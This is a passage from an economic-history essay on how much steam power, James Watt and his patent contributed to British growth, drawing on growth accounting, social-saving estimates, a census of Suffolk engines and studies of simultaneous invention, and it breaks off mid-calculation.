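Steam power spread in Suffolk, a farming county with no mines, as coal became cheaper. Bottomley compiled a census of the county's stationary engines and found that none were built there in the eighteenth century and only 16 were at work in 1837. Total engine power then doubled every six or seven years until at least 1870. Suffolk's coal came by sea, and engines began to multiply while coastal shipping was becoming more productive. In 1842 Ipswich, the county's main port, opened the largest wet dock in Britain, where ships could stay afloat at low tide. As freight costs fell, the price of coal in Suffolk moved closer to its price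 at the pit.

Crafts thinks steam spread slowly mainly because engines weren't worth using widely until they ran at high pressure. But owners in Suffolk began buying engines in numbers before high-pressure engines were common in industry. Cheaper transport was probably just as important as high pressure in places far from a coalfield.

### How fast the economy grew

To judge what steam did for output, it helps to know how fast output grew and why. Economists divide up the growth of an economy by a method called growth accounting. They weight the growth of capital, labour and land by the share of national income that each one earns. Any growth left over is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), a rough measure of technical progress:

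TFP growth = output growth − (s_K × capital growth) − (s_L × labour growth) − (s_N × land growth)

Here s_K, s_L and s_N are the income shares of capital, labour and land. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, applies the formula to Britain. Between 1800 and 1830, capital grew 1.7% a year with a share of 0.25, labour 1.3% with a share of 0.6, and land 0.1% with a share of 0.15. Together they account for 1.22 percentage points of the 1.6% annual growth in output, which leaves 0.38 points for TFP growth. About half of the output growth came from having more workers.

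| Growth, % a year | 1770–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (GDP) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Output per worker | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| TFP | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Economists used to think the Industrial Revolution was much faster than this. A 1981 estimate put TFP growth at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, more than three times the current figure. In the newer data, output per worker rose by only 16% in the fifty years to 1820. Crafts still considers this a good result, because the population was growing so fast that real wages should have fallen by about a quarter if the pattern of earlier centuries had held.

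*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity from wages while allowing for the effect of plagues on the population. It finds no productivity growth in England before 1600. An earlier version of the paper put growth at about 2% a decade from then until 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The later rate is about 0.5% a year, close to Crafts's figures, which he reached by a different method. The paper attributes much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land in production, and less of it to faster technical progress.

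The famous inventions had a small effect on these totals partly because they changed only a few industries. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of British workers even in 1851, and most farming and services changed little.

### Social saving

Growth accounting for the whole economy does not separate steam from other technologies. One way to do so is to estimate a technology's social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines this as the extra amount that society would have to pay, without an innovation, to do what it does with it:

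social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity used after the innovation

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Economists usually express it as a share of national income.

In the best-known calculation for steam, the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that replacing every stationary engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost about 0.2% of national income, with Watt's improvements responsible for roughly half of that. A similar calculation for turnpikes, the toll roads of the period, gives a value of at least 1.65% of national income in 1815. Leunig thinks both calculations were done properly but finds it hard to believe that toll roads were worth eight times as much as the steam engine. He points out that 1800 was very early to measure steam, as Watt's engines then totaled only about 12,000 horsepower.

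Social saving usually overstates the benefit of an invention, because it uses the quantity that people buy after the price has fallen. People gain less than the full price cut on purchases they would not have made at the old price. Leunig calculates the error for a product on which people spend the same total whatever its price. Their actual gain is 69% of the social saving if the price halves, and 26% if it falls to a tenth of its old level.

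### Steam's contribution to productivity

Crafts uses both methods to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. He divides its contribution into a part from cheaper steam power and a part from having more of it.

Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of a horsepower from a stationary steam engine fell from £7.90 to £4.00 at constant prices, a saving of £3.90. Crafts multiplies this saving by Kanefsky's figure of 9.659 million horsepower for 1907 and gets £37.67 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05% a year.

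The rest of the contribution comes from capital deepening, the growth of equipment per worker. Steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09% a year, which brings the total contribution of stationary engines to 0.14% a year.

The same calculation shows why steam contributed so little to growth at first. Horsepower per worker also grew 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so capital deepening contributed just 0.02% a year. Cheaper steam power added almost nothing. Crafts assumes that the only technical progress in those years was in Cornwall, where better engines were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year by the early 1830s.

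He makes similar estimates for railways and steamships:

| Contribution to growth in output per worker, % a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

These totals come from Crafts's 2004 article. His 2003 working paper gave 0.38% for 1850–70 and 0.21% for 1870–1910 because it excluded steamships.

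Steam accounted for about 6% of the growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and nearly 30% between 1830 and 1860. Crafts (2004) concludes in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that technological change explains the whole acceleration in output per worker, so most of the early acceleration must have come from technologies other than steam.

Railways made up most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870, and they spread much faster than factory engines had. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first major line, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including its main routes. Building this network took only about twenty years, but it followed more than a century of work on the steam engine.

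Steamships took longer to spread. A steamship crossed the Atlantic in 1838, but the ships of that time burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the coal took up much of their cargo space. Engineers had halved that figure by the early 1850s and halved it again by 1870. Even then, steam was economic only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, ships could profitably steam from Britain to the Far East.

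Crafts counts a lag of about 80 years from Watt's patent to 1850, when the period of steam's peak contribution began. Elsewhere he gives about 100 years, which runs to the end of that period. He puts the lag for electricity in the United States at about 40 years. Even at its peak, steam contributed less per year than computing and telecommunications did in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when they added 0.68% a year.

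Crafts's estimates leave out spillovers, the productivity gains that steam made possible in other industries and that its price did not reflect. He thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. They may have been much larger later, when smoother engines made it easier to concentrate factories in cities and cheaper shipping let countries specialise. Including them would raise the estimate of steam's contribution, mostly after 1850.

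### A new count of engines

Bottomley argues that all these estimates rest on a serious undercount. Kanefsky's figure for 1870 relies heavily on the Factory Return, a government survey by inspectors whose main job was to enforce factory laws. Until 1860 their returns covered only textiles. The 1870 return was much broader, but it still left out mines, flour mills and public utilities, and only eight English counties reported in full. Kanefsky added estimates for what was missing, but Bottomley thinks he added too little. Even the return for Suffolk, one of the eight counties, lists only three silk mills, while a directory from the previous year lists 14.

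Bottomley compiled his own census from local engine-makers' records, newspapers, tax records and trade directories. He finds 5,186 horsepower in use in Suffolk in 1870, compared with 1,792 in the official return. About 1,500 of this was in uses the return was not meant to cover, mainly flour milling. In the industries it did cover, he finds 3,643 horsepower, about twice the official figure.

The census involves some guesswork. Only about two-thirds of the engines have a documented horsepower, which is usually nominal. Bottomley converts nominal to indicated horsepower by multiplying by 1.5 for most engines built before 1850, and by as much as 3.5 for those built in the 1860s. Lower multipliers for the later engines would reduce the total only to 4,627, so this choice has little effect on the result. He also leaves out portable engines, which were common on farms. He estimates very roughly,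 from American figures, that British farms were using about 560,000 horsepower in 1870, whereas Crafts describes agriculture at that date as virtually untouched by steam.

Bottomley's national estimate is less secure, because he assumes that inspectors everywhere missed the same proportion of manufacturing power as they did in Suffolk. On that assumption, the United Kingdom had about 3.3 million horsepower in 1870, 60% more than Kanefsky's total. This may be too high, because Yorkshire's return listed over a hundred times as much steam power as Suffolk's, and inspectors may have been less likely to miss a large mill than a small workshop. Bottomley thinks the estimate could also be too low, because Suffolk's inspector was unusually diligent and most counties' returns were incomplete.

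Resolving an inconsistency in the Suffolk figures might also reduce the gap. The county return lists 167 foundry workers, while a separate return for Ipswich, which is in Suffolk, lists 1,523. Bottomley regards the two as irreconcilable, but they would be consistent if the county return excluded Ipswich. The official total would then be 2,297 horsepower instead of 1,792, and repeating Bottomley's national calculation with that number gives a total about a third above Kanefsky's.

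### Tasks that only steam could do

Bottomley also argues that water and wind could not always have replaced steam, even at extra cost. A better-than-average waterwheel produced about 40 horsepower and needed a river with enough of a drop. London's four main sewage pumping stations had a combined 2,528 horsepower. Matching them would have required more than sixty wheels on the small rivers feeding the Thames, and Bottomley doubts that those rivers had a suitable site for even one.

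Steam could be necessary for small jobs too. In 1858 advisers on the water supply of Bury St Edmunds, a town in Suffolk, found that the river did not fall far enough for water power. The steam engine the town installed the next year produced only about 8 horsepower. Wind was no better for large or steady work. A steam flour mill built in Ipswich in 1846 had about as much power as all the town's windmills together, and it could run on calm days.

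Some benefits of this pumping do not appear in national income. Bottomley cites an estimate that spending on sanitation explains up to 60% of the fall in urban death rates in England between 1861 and 1900. Crafts's figures measure output per worker, so they do not include longer lives.

The argument about substitutes is a stronger objection to von Tunzelmann's estimate than to Crafts's. Von Tunzelmann had to estimate the cost of replacing steam with water and wind, but there is no such cost where neither could do the job. Crafts compares later steam engines with earlier ones, so he does not need to assume a river was available. However, his method counts a new pumping station only as a supply of cheaper horsepower and leaves out anything else it made possible.

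### A larger effect, but still a late one

The new count would raise Crafts's estimates modestly. If stationary steam power was the full 60% higher than he counted in both 1850 and 1870, the contribution of stationary engines between those years would rise in proportion, from 0.12% a year to about 0.19%, and steam's total contribution would rise from 0.41% to about 0.48%.

The case for changing the dates is weaker. Bottomley's revisions are for 1850 and 1870, well after the conventional end of the Industrial Revolution, and steam use in Suffolk began to grow rapidly only after 1837. He accepts that finding more engines in those years does not show that steam caused the Industrial Revolution.

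Lancashire and Yorkshire are harder to judge. They had cheap coal long before Suffolk did, and Bottomley thinks steam may have spread earlier and more widely across the country than the standard figures suggest. Testing this would take a similar census of an industrial county, which he says would mean collecting details of tens of thousands of engines by hand.

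## How much later progress would have been without one inventor

James Watt has one of the strongest reputations of any inventor for changing history, so his engine is a good test of how much one inventor can matter. Von Tunzelmann's social saving for 1800 is also an estimate of what Britain would have lost without that engine. Crafts reports that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had not invented it in 1769. Replacing steam engines of every kind would have lowered national income by about 0.2%.

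The estimate removes all engines of Watt's design. Bruland and Smith (2013), in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution*, note that this includes pirate copies as well as Watt's own engines. The estimate assumes that nobody else thinks of a separate condenser in the 31 years to 1800, and that owners burn more coal in Newcomen engines instead. That probably exaggerates the effect of losing Watt himself, since somebody else could have had the idea in that time. According to Bottomley, von Tunzelmann considered the 0.2% an upper bound because it makes no deduction for pollution or for deaths in industrial accidents.

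### From lost output to lost time

A growing economy soon makes up a small loss. If output is lower by a fraction L and grows at a rate g, it reaches the missing level after about

delay = L / g

years. Crafts puts the growth of total output at 1.7% a year between 1780 and 1831. Von Tunzelmann's more exact figure for Watt's engine is 0.11%, and 0.11 divided by 1.7 is 0.065 of a year, or about 24 days. For all steam engines, 0.2 divided by 1.7 gives about 43 days. On these figures, Britain without Watt's engine would have reached its actual output of 1 January 1800 on about 25 January. Without any steam engines, it would have got there in the middle of February.

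The answer depends heavily on the growth rate used. Total output grew quickly in these years partly because the population did, and the population would presumably have grown without Watt. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* cites an estimate by Crafts that output per head rose only 0.35% a year between 1780 and 1801. At that rate, the economy needs nearly four months to make up 0.11%, and about seven months to make up 0.2%. The per-head rate is better for estimating how much later people would have reached the same standard of living.

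Both versions measure a delay in total output, not in steam technology. Without the inventor, Britain in late January 1800 would have had the same income as the real Britain, but its best engines would have been about thirty years behind.

### Whether Britain had anything to fall back on

The calculation is valid only if something else could have done the engines' work. This is easy to accept for Watt's engine, because Newcomen's steam engine, which Smeaton had already improved, could have done the work instead.

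This claim is harder to accept for steam as a whole, and especially for draining deep mines. Miners in central Europe did have an alternative, a system of water-powered pumps called the *Stangenkunst*, which engineers in Saxony and Slovakia developed in about 1540. By 1600 it could drain mines 700 or 800 feet deep, according to Nuvolari. Attempts to bring it to Britain failed, and the historian Graham Hollister-Short thinks that British mine pumping was 100 to 150 years behind the best in Europe by the end of the seventeenth century. If he is right, British mines took up steam quickly partly because they lacked a good alternative. Without steam, Britain might eventually have copied the European pumps, but the historian J. R. Harris argues that many British mines could not have used them because of where the ore and the streams lay.

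People can also build more of a substitute if they need it. When the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what American railways were worth in 1890, he assumed that without them the country would have dug another 5,000 miles of canals, and used detailed maps to work out where they could go. He put the value of the railways' freight traffic at just under 5% of national income. Leunig reports that Fogel thought the figure would have been 30% or more if the country had had no canals and railways had replaced wagons. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, are about 20% to 40%. The same invention can therefore be worth several times as much in one country as in another, depending on what people would have used instead.

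Von Tunzelmann also assumed that steam differed from its substitutes only in cost. Bottomley rejects this assumption because some jobs needed more power than any nearby river could supply. A similar objection applies on a smaller scale to Watt's rotary engine, because no Newcomen engine could turn spinning machinery smoothly. Von Tunzelmann did look separately for benefits that a cost comparison would miss, such as better cotton yarn and the demand for iron to build engines, but he judged them minor before 1847.

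His count of engines is also out of date. He used a list of 1,330 engines built in Britain in the eighteenth century, but Bottomley notes that later research raised the number to 2,500. If the missing engines were like the others, the value of all steam power in 1800 rises from 0.2% of national income to just under 0.4%, and the delay rises from 43 days to about 80.

These corrections matter less than whether later inventions depended on the missing one. If they did, the loss would grow with time instead of staying at 0.1%. Cotton machinery did not depend on Watt, since inventors had developed it for other kinds of power. Locomotives might also have arrived on time without him, because Trevithick's high-pressure engine had no condenser. But the record-breaking Cornish pumping engines combined high-pressure steam with a condenser, so they would have had to wait until somebody invented one.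 An estimate for 1800 is too early to include these later engines.

### If all of steam had come ten years late

A harsher test delays the whole development of steam by ten years. Britain in 1870 would have only the engines and railways it actually had in 1860, and would lack the output that steam added in between. Crafts estimated in 2003 that steam added 0.38% a year, or 3.8% over the decade. Total output was growing by 2.4% a year, so the economy would be about a year and a half behind.

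The general rule is

delay in output = delay in the technology × (c / g)

where c is what the technology adds to growth each year and g is the growth rate of the economy. For steam, c / g is 0.38 / 2.4, or about 16%. A ten-year delay in a technology sets the economy back by the full ten years only if that technology is responsible for all of its growth.

Crafts's later estimate, which includes steamships, raises the delay to 1.7 years, and adding the extra engines implied by Bottomley's census raises it to two. As for 1800, the delay is longer when calculated from growth in output per worker. That growth was only 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860, so making up 3.8% would take about four years.

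Even the year and a half is more than twenty times the 24 days for Watt's engine, partly because the harsher test removes ten years of progress in the whole technology, at a time when steam was far more widespread than in 1800. The result depends heavily on the date. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that railways in England and Wales saved £9.7 million in 1850, when they were only twenty years old. That was about 1.9% of Britain's £523 million output, or nine months of growth at 2.4% a year.

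The two tests also use different methods. Von Tunzelmann and Hawke estimated social savings, which assume that people would otherwise have invested the money spent on engines elsewhere at a normal return. The 0.38% comes from growth accounting, which counts the return on steam equipment as part of steam's contribution and so implies that nobody would have invested the money in anything else. Crafts suspects that many economists would expect the true figure to fall between the two, and warns that the accounting figure does not measure how much faster the economy grew because of steam. But the accounting figure also leaves out spillovers into other industries. If these had doubled steam's contribution, a ten-year delay would have lost the economy about three years of growth.

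Losing one inventor would not delay a whole technology by ten years unless nobody else was ready to do the same work.

### Lists of simultaneous inventions

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Without Bell, the telephone would have arrived at about the same time. The engineer Brian Potter, who tells this story in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, also mentions the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s. High-pressure steam engines are another example, since Trevithick and Woolf brought them to Cornish mines at almost the same time.

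In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases of simultaneous invention. The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several such lists into a catalogue of 1,546. Kelly (2010), in a book on the direction of technological change, takes this as evidence that inventors are more or less interchangeable. The legal scholar Lemley goes almost as far in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, concluding from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies that nearly all of them were invented independently by two or more teams at about the same time.

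The sociologist Robert Merton argued that simultaneous discovery is normal and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. He thought most of these would have had a second discoverer if the first had not published. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, Merton's evidence was that scientists worry so much about being first, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else was close to the same discovery.

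Merton's argument is plausible but hard to test, because repeated discoveries support it and even a discovery made only once can be explained as one that somebody else was about to make. Scientists' worries about being beaten to a discovery are better evidence, though they show only that researchers think they have rivals.

A more basic problem is that the lists include discoveries made more than once, but not the ones compilers could have found that only one person made. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that without a count of these, the lists show only that simultaneous discovery is possible. Compilers are also more likely to know about famous inventions, which attract more rivals than obscure ones because people can see in advance that success would be valuable.

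It is also unclear when two inventions are the same. The light bulb counts as a triple invention if Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all made "a light bulb", but perhaps not if the invention is a bulb that households could afford to use. A broad definition can make estimates of delay badly wrong, because a rival with a lamp that burns out quickly may be years away from one that people will buy.

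### How often ordinary discoveries happen twice

Some researchers have tried to estimate how often someone else gets to a result first. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether this had happened to them. Nearly two-thirds said it had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy estimates that if these projects were half finished on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

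Structural biology provides a more direct count. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein normally deposit it in a shared database before they publish, and the entry stays confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore identify cases where two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In another study, of new technical words in evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of the words were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks the true rate is closer to 2% or 3%.

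Other methods give far lower numbers. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, searched a database of 29.3 million medical papers for pairs that later authors habitually cite together, and found 10,927. That is fewer than one paper in a thousand, but his method must miss many pairs, because it can detect one only if both papers have several citations and the full text of enough later papers is available.

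The American patent office used to hold a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. A decision usually took a few years, so Clancy compares these cases with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, which gives a rate of about 0.02%. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that several teams can share credit for a discovery in science but not under patent law. An inventor who learns of a rival's patent has good reason to drop the project quietly, so a count of patents will miss rivals that a count of scientific papers might reveal.

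Clancy also counts patent applications that inventors abandoned after the patent office cited an earlier patent against them. From these he estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over the following decade. This could be too high, because some applicants may have been adapting a patent they already knew about, or too low, because other inventors will have found the earlier patent and never applied.

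The low rates and Lemley's "almost all" can both be right, because Lemley's surveys cover significant technologies, while these studies mostly cover ordinary papers and patents. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for other ideas.

The aggregate delay depends on how long the world would have waited for a second discoverer. If other researchers have a constant 2% to 3% chance of making a given discovery each year, the probability that nobody makes it in twenty years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Most ordinary discoveries would then stay unmade for at least two decades if their discoverers gave up. However, the yearly chance could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects.

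Wars provide a partial test, because they separate groups of scientists who would normally read each other's work. After the First World War began, scientists' citations to papers from the other side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike every year until the war ended. If discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things.

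The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built fields in Moscow that few Americans worked in. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before a colleague from the Soviet Union told him, around 1990, that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such questions. This is good evidence that an idea can go undiscovered for decades after it becomes possible to find. It is weaker evidence about engines or telephones, because inventors in every country had the same problems to solve, such as flooded mines and slow postal services.

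### A model of independent teams

A simple model shows why the number of rivals matters so much. Suppose that n teams work independently on the same invention, and that each has a chance p of succeeding in any given year. Their combined chance is about np a year, so the expected wait for the first success is about

1 / (np) years.

If p is 10%, five teams need two years on average. With one team fewer, the wait is 2.5 years. Two teams need five years, but one team alone needs ten. Losing one of five teams therefore costs six months, while losing one of two costs five years. (The formula is exact if success can come at any moment. If teams can succeed only once a year, five teams need 2.4 years and four need 2.9, so the difference hardly changes.)

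The extra wait from losing one of n teams is

1 / ((n − 1)p) − 1 / (np) = 1 / (n(n − 1)p)

which shrinks roughly with the square of the number of teams. With ten teams it is about 40 days. The same arithmetic is why the number of AI laboratories affects how much an accident at one of them could delay the field.

These figures apply to a team that drops out before anyone knows who will win. Questions about history are usually about losing the winner, which causes a longer delay. Suppose five teams are at work and the one about to succeed disappears. The other four are no closer to success than before, so they need another 2.5 years on average. If there were only two teams, the remaining one would need another ten years on average. In this model, the delay without Watt depends on how many other people were looking for a way to stop wasting steam in 1765 and how good their chances were.

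The model also assumes that all teams are equally good, so it can understate how much one of them matters. If one team has a 30% chance of success each year and four others have 5% each, the expected wait is still two years, because the chances add up to 50%. Without the best team, the expected wait rises to five years.

Teams working on the same invention often face the same obstacle. Badly made cylinders held Watt back and would have held back any rival. While every team is waiting for better workmanship, losing one of them delays progress little. The number of teams matters again once the obstacle is gone.

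New teams may also join when an old one disappears. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied fields in the life sciences after a leading researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators publish less in the field afterwards, but outsiders publish more, and their papers are unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders draw on different earlier work, so the field seems to change direction more than it slows down. This suggests that the model overstates the delay from losing a dominant figure, at least in an established field that outsiders can enter. The study doesn't show that the newcomers make the same discoveries the dead scientist would have made.

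One way to judge the usual strength of the competition is to ask how long inventions took to appear after they became possible. Potter did this with the AI system Claude in a second essay, excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. For each of 166 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, Claude estimated when the invention became plausible and when it later became straightforward. More than half of the inventions appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward, and 90% within fifty. In the model, an average wait of ten years means that all the teams together had about a 10% chance of success each year.

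Thirty inventions appeared more than a century after they became plausible, and 29 of these came before 1900. Some had to wait for demand. Elisha Otis's safety brake for lifts, for instance, was not much use until there were more lifts. But Potter thinks that a few, including the safety pin, would have been useful much earlier and that nobody thought of them. The dates are an AI's best guesses, and he isn't certain they are accurate. The pattern is still some evidence that long waits became rarer and that losing a single inventor came to matter less.

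### Penicillin

Medical inventions had the longest waits in Potter's data. He suggests that inventors may have been reluctant to experiment on patients, and with good reason. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose for a general anaesthetic.

Penicillin is the hardest case for the view that important inventions would have come at about the same time without their inventors. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and killed the bacteria around it. Lemley's exception to his own rule is that inventions with a single inventor often come from an accident or an error, and penicillin fits it. Nobody could have planned the contamination, so there was no race to discover it.

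The development of penicillin into a drug is harder to reconcile with the idea that inventions are inevitable. After Fleming published his discovery in 1929, any laboratory could have tried to turn the mould's product into a drug, but for about a decade hardly any tried seriously. Penicillin was unstable and difficult to purify, and Fleming thought it would be useful mainly on the surface of the body. At the end of the 1930s, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford set out to purify enough of it to inject, and in 1940 they showed that it could save infected mice.

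In the model's terms, n was close to zero for most of that decade. The benefit would have been enormous and the crucial fact was in print, but when nobody is trying, the expected wait is very long, however good a serious team's chances would be. Having independent teams would not have helped either, because the discoverer's low expectations for the drug gave most of them the same reason to look elsewhere. Without Florey and Chain, the neglect could have continued for years.

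Some antibiotic would very likely still have reached patients in the 1940s or soon afterwards, though perhaps not penicillin. Other people were beginning to look for drugs of this kind. In 1939 the microbiologist René Dubos, in New York, isolated a different bacteria-killing substance from a soil microbe. The Second World War also gave governments an urgent reason to pay for treatments for infected wounds.

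Dividing lost output by the growth rate would also be a poor measure of the harm done by the wasted decade. Most of the people who died of infections that penicillin could have cured would barely have changed national income if they had lived.

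## How patents and accidents slowed some technologies

Parliament extended James Watt's patent on the separate condenser, so it ran from 1769 to 1800, more than twice the usual fourteen years. High-pressure engines came into use almost as soon as the patent expired. Some economists think it had kept these engines off the market and so delayed the Industrial Revolution. Others think engineers avoided high pressure mainly because they expected boilers to explode, as one of Trevithick's did in 1803.

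### The case against Watt's patent

The best-known attack on Watt's patent comes from the economists Boldrin and Levine, in *James Watt*, an excerpt from their 2008 book against patents and copyright. They argue that Watt could stop rivals from improving on his design because any good new engine needed a separate condenser, which his patent covered. In 1781 the engineer Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder compound engine that also used a separate condenser. A court ruled for Boulton and Watt in 1799, and compounding then stalled until Arthur Woolf revived it in 1804.

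Boldrin and Levine conclude that Watt's patent also delayed high-pressure steam engines, even those without a condenser, by about 16 years. Watt's employee William Murdoch developed one for a steam carriage in the early 1780s. Boulton and Watt added the idea to their patent, which prevented Murdoch from pursuing it, but they never spent any money on it themselves.

Boldrin and Levine are less sure about the Industrial Revolution as a whole. In an earlier draft, they stated as a finding that Watt's legal efforts set it back by "a decade or two", but in the book they only ask whether this happened.

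Nuvolari agrees with much of their case. He reports that Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to several Cornish engineers who were working on improvements, and he thinks the patent seriously harmed innovation. The Cornish mines resented the firm so much that they stopped ordering its engines after 1800.

Boldrin and Levine's figures for the spread of steam are weaker evidence. They calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it. But the yearly additions would have risen even at a constant growth rate. On Kanefsky's estimates, which they use, steam power grew by 5.0% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 5.3% a year from 1800 to 1830. The growth rate hardly changed after the patent expired, though it might have been higher before 1800 without the patent.

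They also point out that fuel efficiency changed little under the patent and then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. The timing only partly fits their explanation, because some of that gain came from Cornish engines recovering from a decade of neglect after the patent expired.

### Why high pressure came after 1800

The economists Selgin and Turner replied in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) that the two-decade claim rested on distorted history. In *Watt, Again?* (2009), they argued that the book repeated many of the same mistakes. *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011) accepts that high-pressure steam developed only after the patent expired, but attributes the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous.

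According to Langlois's *Intellectual Steam* (2010), Selgin and Turner argue that English law did not allow anyone to patent a general idea, so Watt could patent a particular device, the condenser, but not the use of high-pressure steam. His 1769 specification mentioned engines that discharge their steam into the open air, but if Selgin and Turner are right, this gave him no control over such engines.

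In 1804 an engineer called Dixon refused to pay Trevithick royalties, arguing that Watt had already described engines like his. Trevithick consulted three barristers, who all told him that Watt's words would not count against his patent. His letters appear in *Life of Richard Trevithick by F. Trevithick*, written by his son Francis, who takes his father's side throughout. The barristers were advising a client on whether his own patent was valid, not on whether he would have infringed Watt's. Still, their advice suggests that a passing mention in a specification carried little legal weight.

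Selgin and Turner even suggest that Watt's patent may have hastened the development of high-pressure steam, because Trevithick wanted an engine that owed Watt nothing. Trevithick's biography partly supports this. He gave evidence in the Watt lawsuits in 1796, and around that time he was talking about an engine driven by the force of steam alone. He built models within a year or so and full-size engines from about 1800. This timing could fit an inventor waiting for a patent to expire, but a few years is also a reasonable time to turn a model into a working engine.

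The United States offers a better test of whether Watt's patent held back high-pressure engines, since English patents did not apply there. Oliver Evans had a high-pressure engine of about five horsepower running in Philadelphia by 1802, according to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the American steamboat. If Watt's patent had been the main obstacle, Americans would probably have built such engines well before the British, but both did so at about the same time. The comparison is imperfect because America had far fewer engine-builders.

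Both countries had trouble making strong boilers. Wrought iron was the best material, but boilermakers had to join many small plates, and the joints leaked. In the late eighteenth century, Henry Cort's process for refining iron made it possible to roll plates up to about five feet long, and better machine tools let workshops drill holes and make rivets to consistent sizes. These improvements came in the decades around 1800, which could explain why high-pressure engines appeared when they did in both countries. *High-Pressure, Part I* also attributes part of the delay to Watt, though more to his influence on other engineers than to his patent.

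### Whether Watt blocked Hornblower

The patent did cover Hornblower's compound engine, so the dispute here is about how Boulton and Watt used their patent. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, argues from archival records that they were reluctant to go to court and were ultimately willing to license the condenser. According to Haber and Lamoreaux (2021), in *The Battle Over Patents*, Boulton and Watt took no legal action against Hornblower until 1799, eighteen years after he patented his engine and one year before their own patent expired. They thought their patent might not survive a trial, and for a while they could collect royalties from many of the mines that bought his engines.

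Hornblower also stood to earn more by improving his engine, because he charged customers a third of their fuel savings compared with Watt's. Haber and Lamoreaux conclude that if he failed to beat Watt's engine, it was because the task was too hard or he wasn't good enough.

Hornblower was free to work, but the patent may still have done harm. Boulton and Watt had already taken another Cornish engine-builder, Edward Bull, to court by 1795, so Hornblower's customers knew they risked legal action. Lord Kenyon, one of the judges who found for Watt in 1799, nevertheless thought that patents led to "great oppression" of "inferior mechanics" (quoted in Bottomley, *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, 2016).

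The two sides may also mean different things by licensing. Boulton and Watt could collect royalties from mines that used a rival's engine and still refuse to let rival engine-makers build engines with the condenser. Both sides have commitments outside this dispute. Boldrin and Levine want to abolish patents, while the programme behind Haber and Lamoreaux's volume benefited from gifts to Stanford's Hoover Institution by InterDigital, Pfizer and Qualcomm, which all depend heavily on patents.

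Watt's patent probably delayed some improvements to condensing engines, by years rather than decades. The evidence that it delayed high-pressure steam is much weaker.

### What a 16-year delay would have cost

Boldrin and Levine argue that Watt's patent delayed high-pressure steam by 16 years. Langlois thinks Selgin and Turner are right to mock the idea that it delayed the Industrial Revolution for long, because national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. But that figure measures Britain's gain from Watt's engine and leaves out any loss from the patent delaying other people's engines.

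A better test is to multiply the 16 years by steam's share of economic growth. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02% a year between 1800 and 1830, when total output grew by 1.6% a year. The delay in output would be

16 × 0.02 / 1.6 = 0.2 years,

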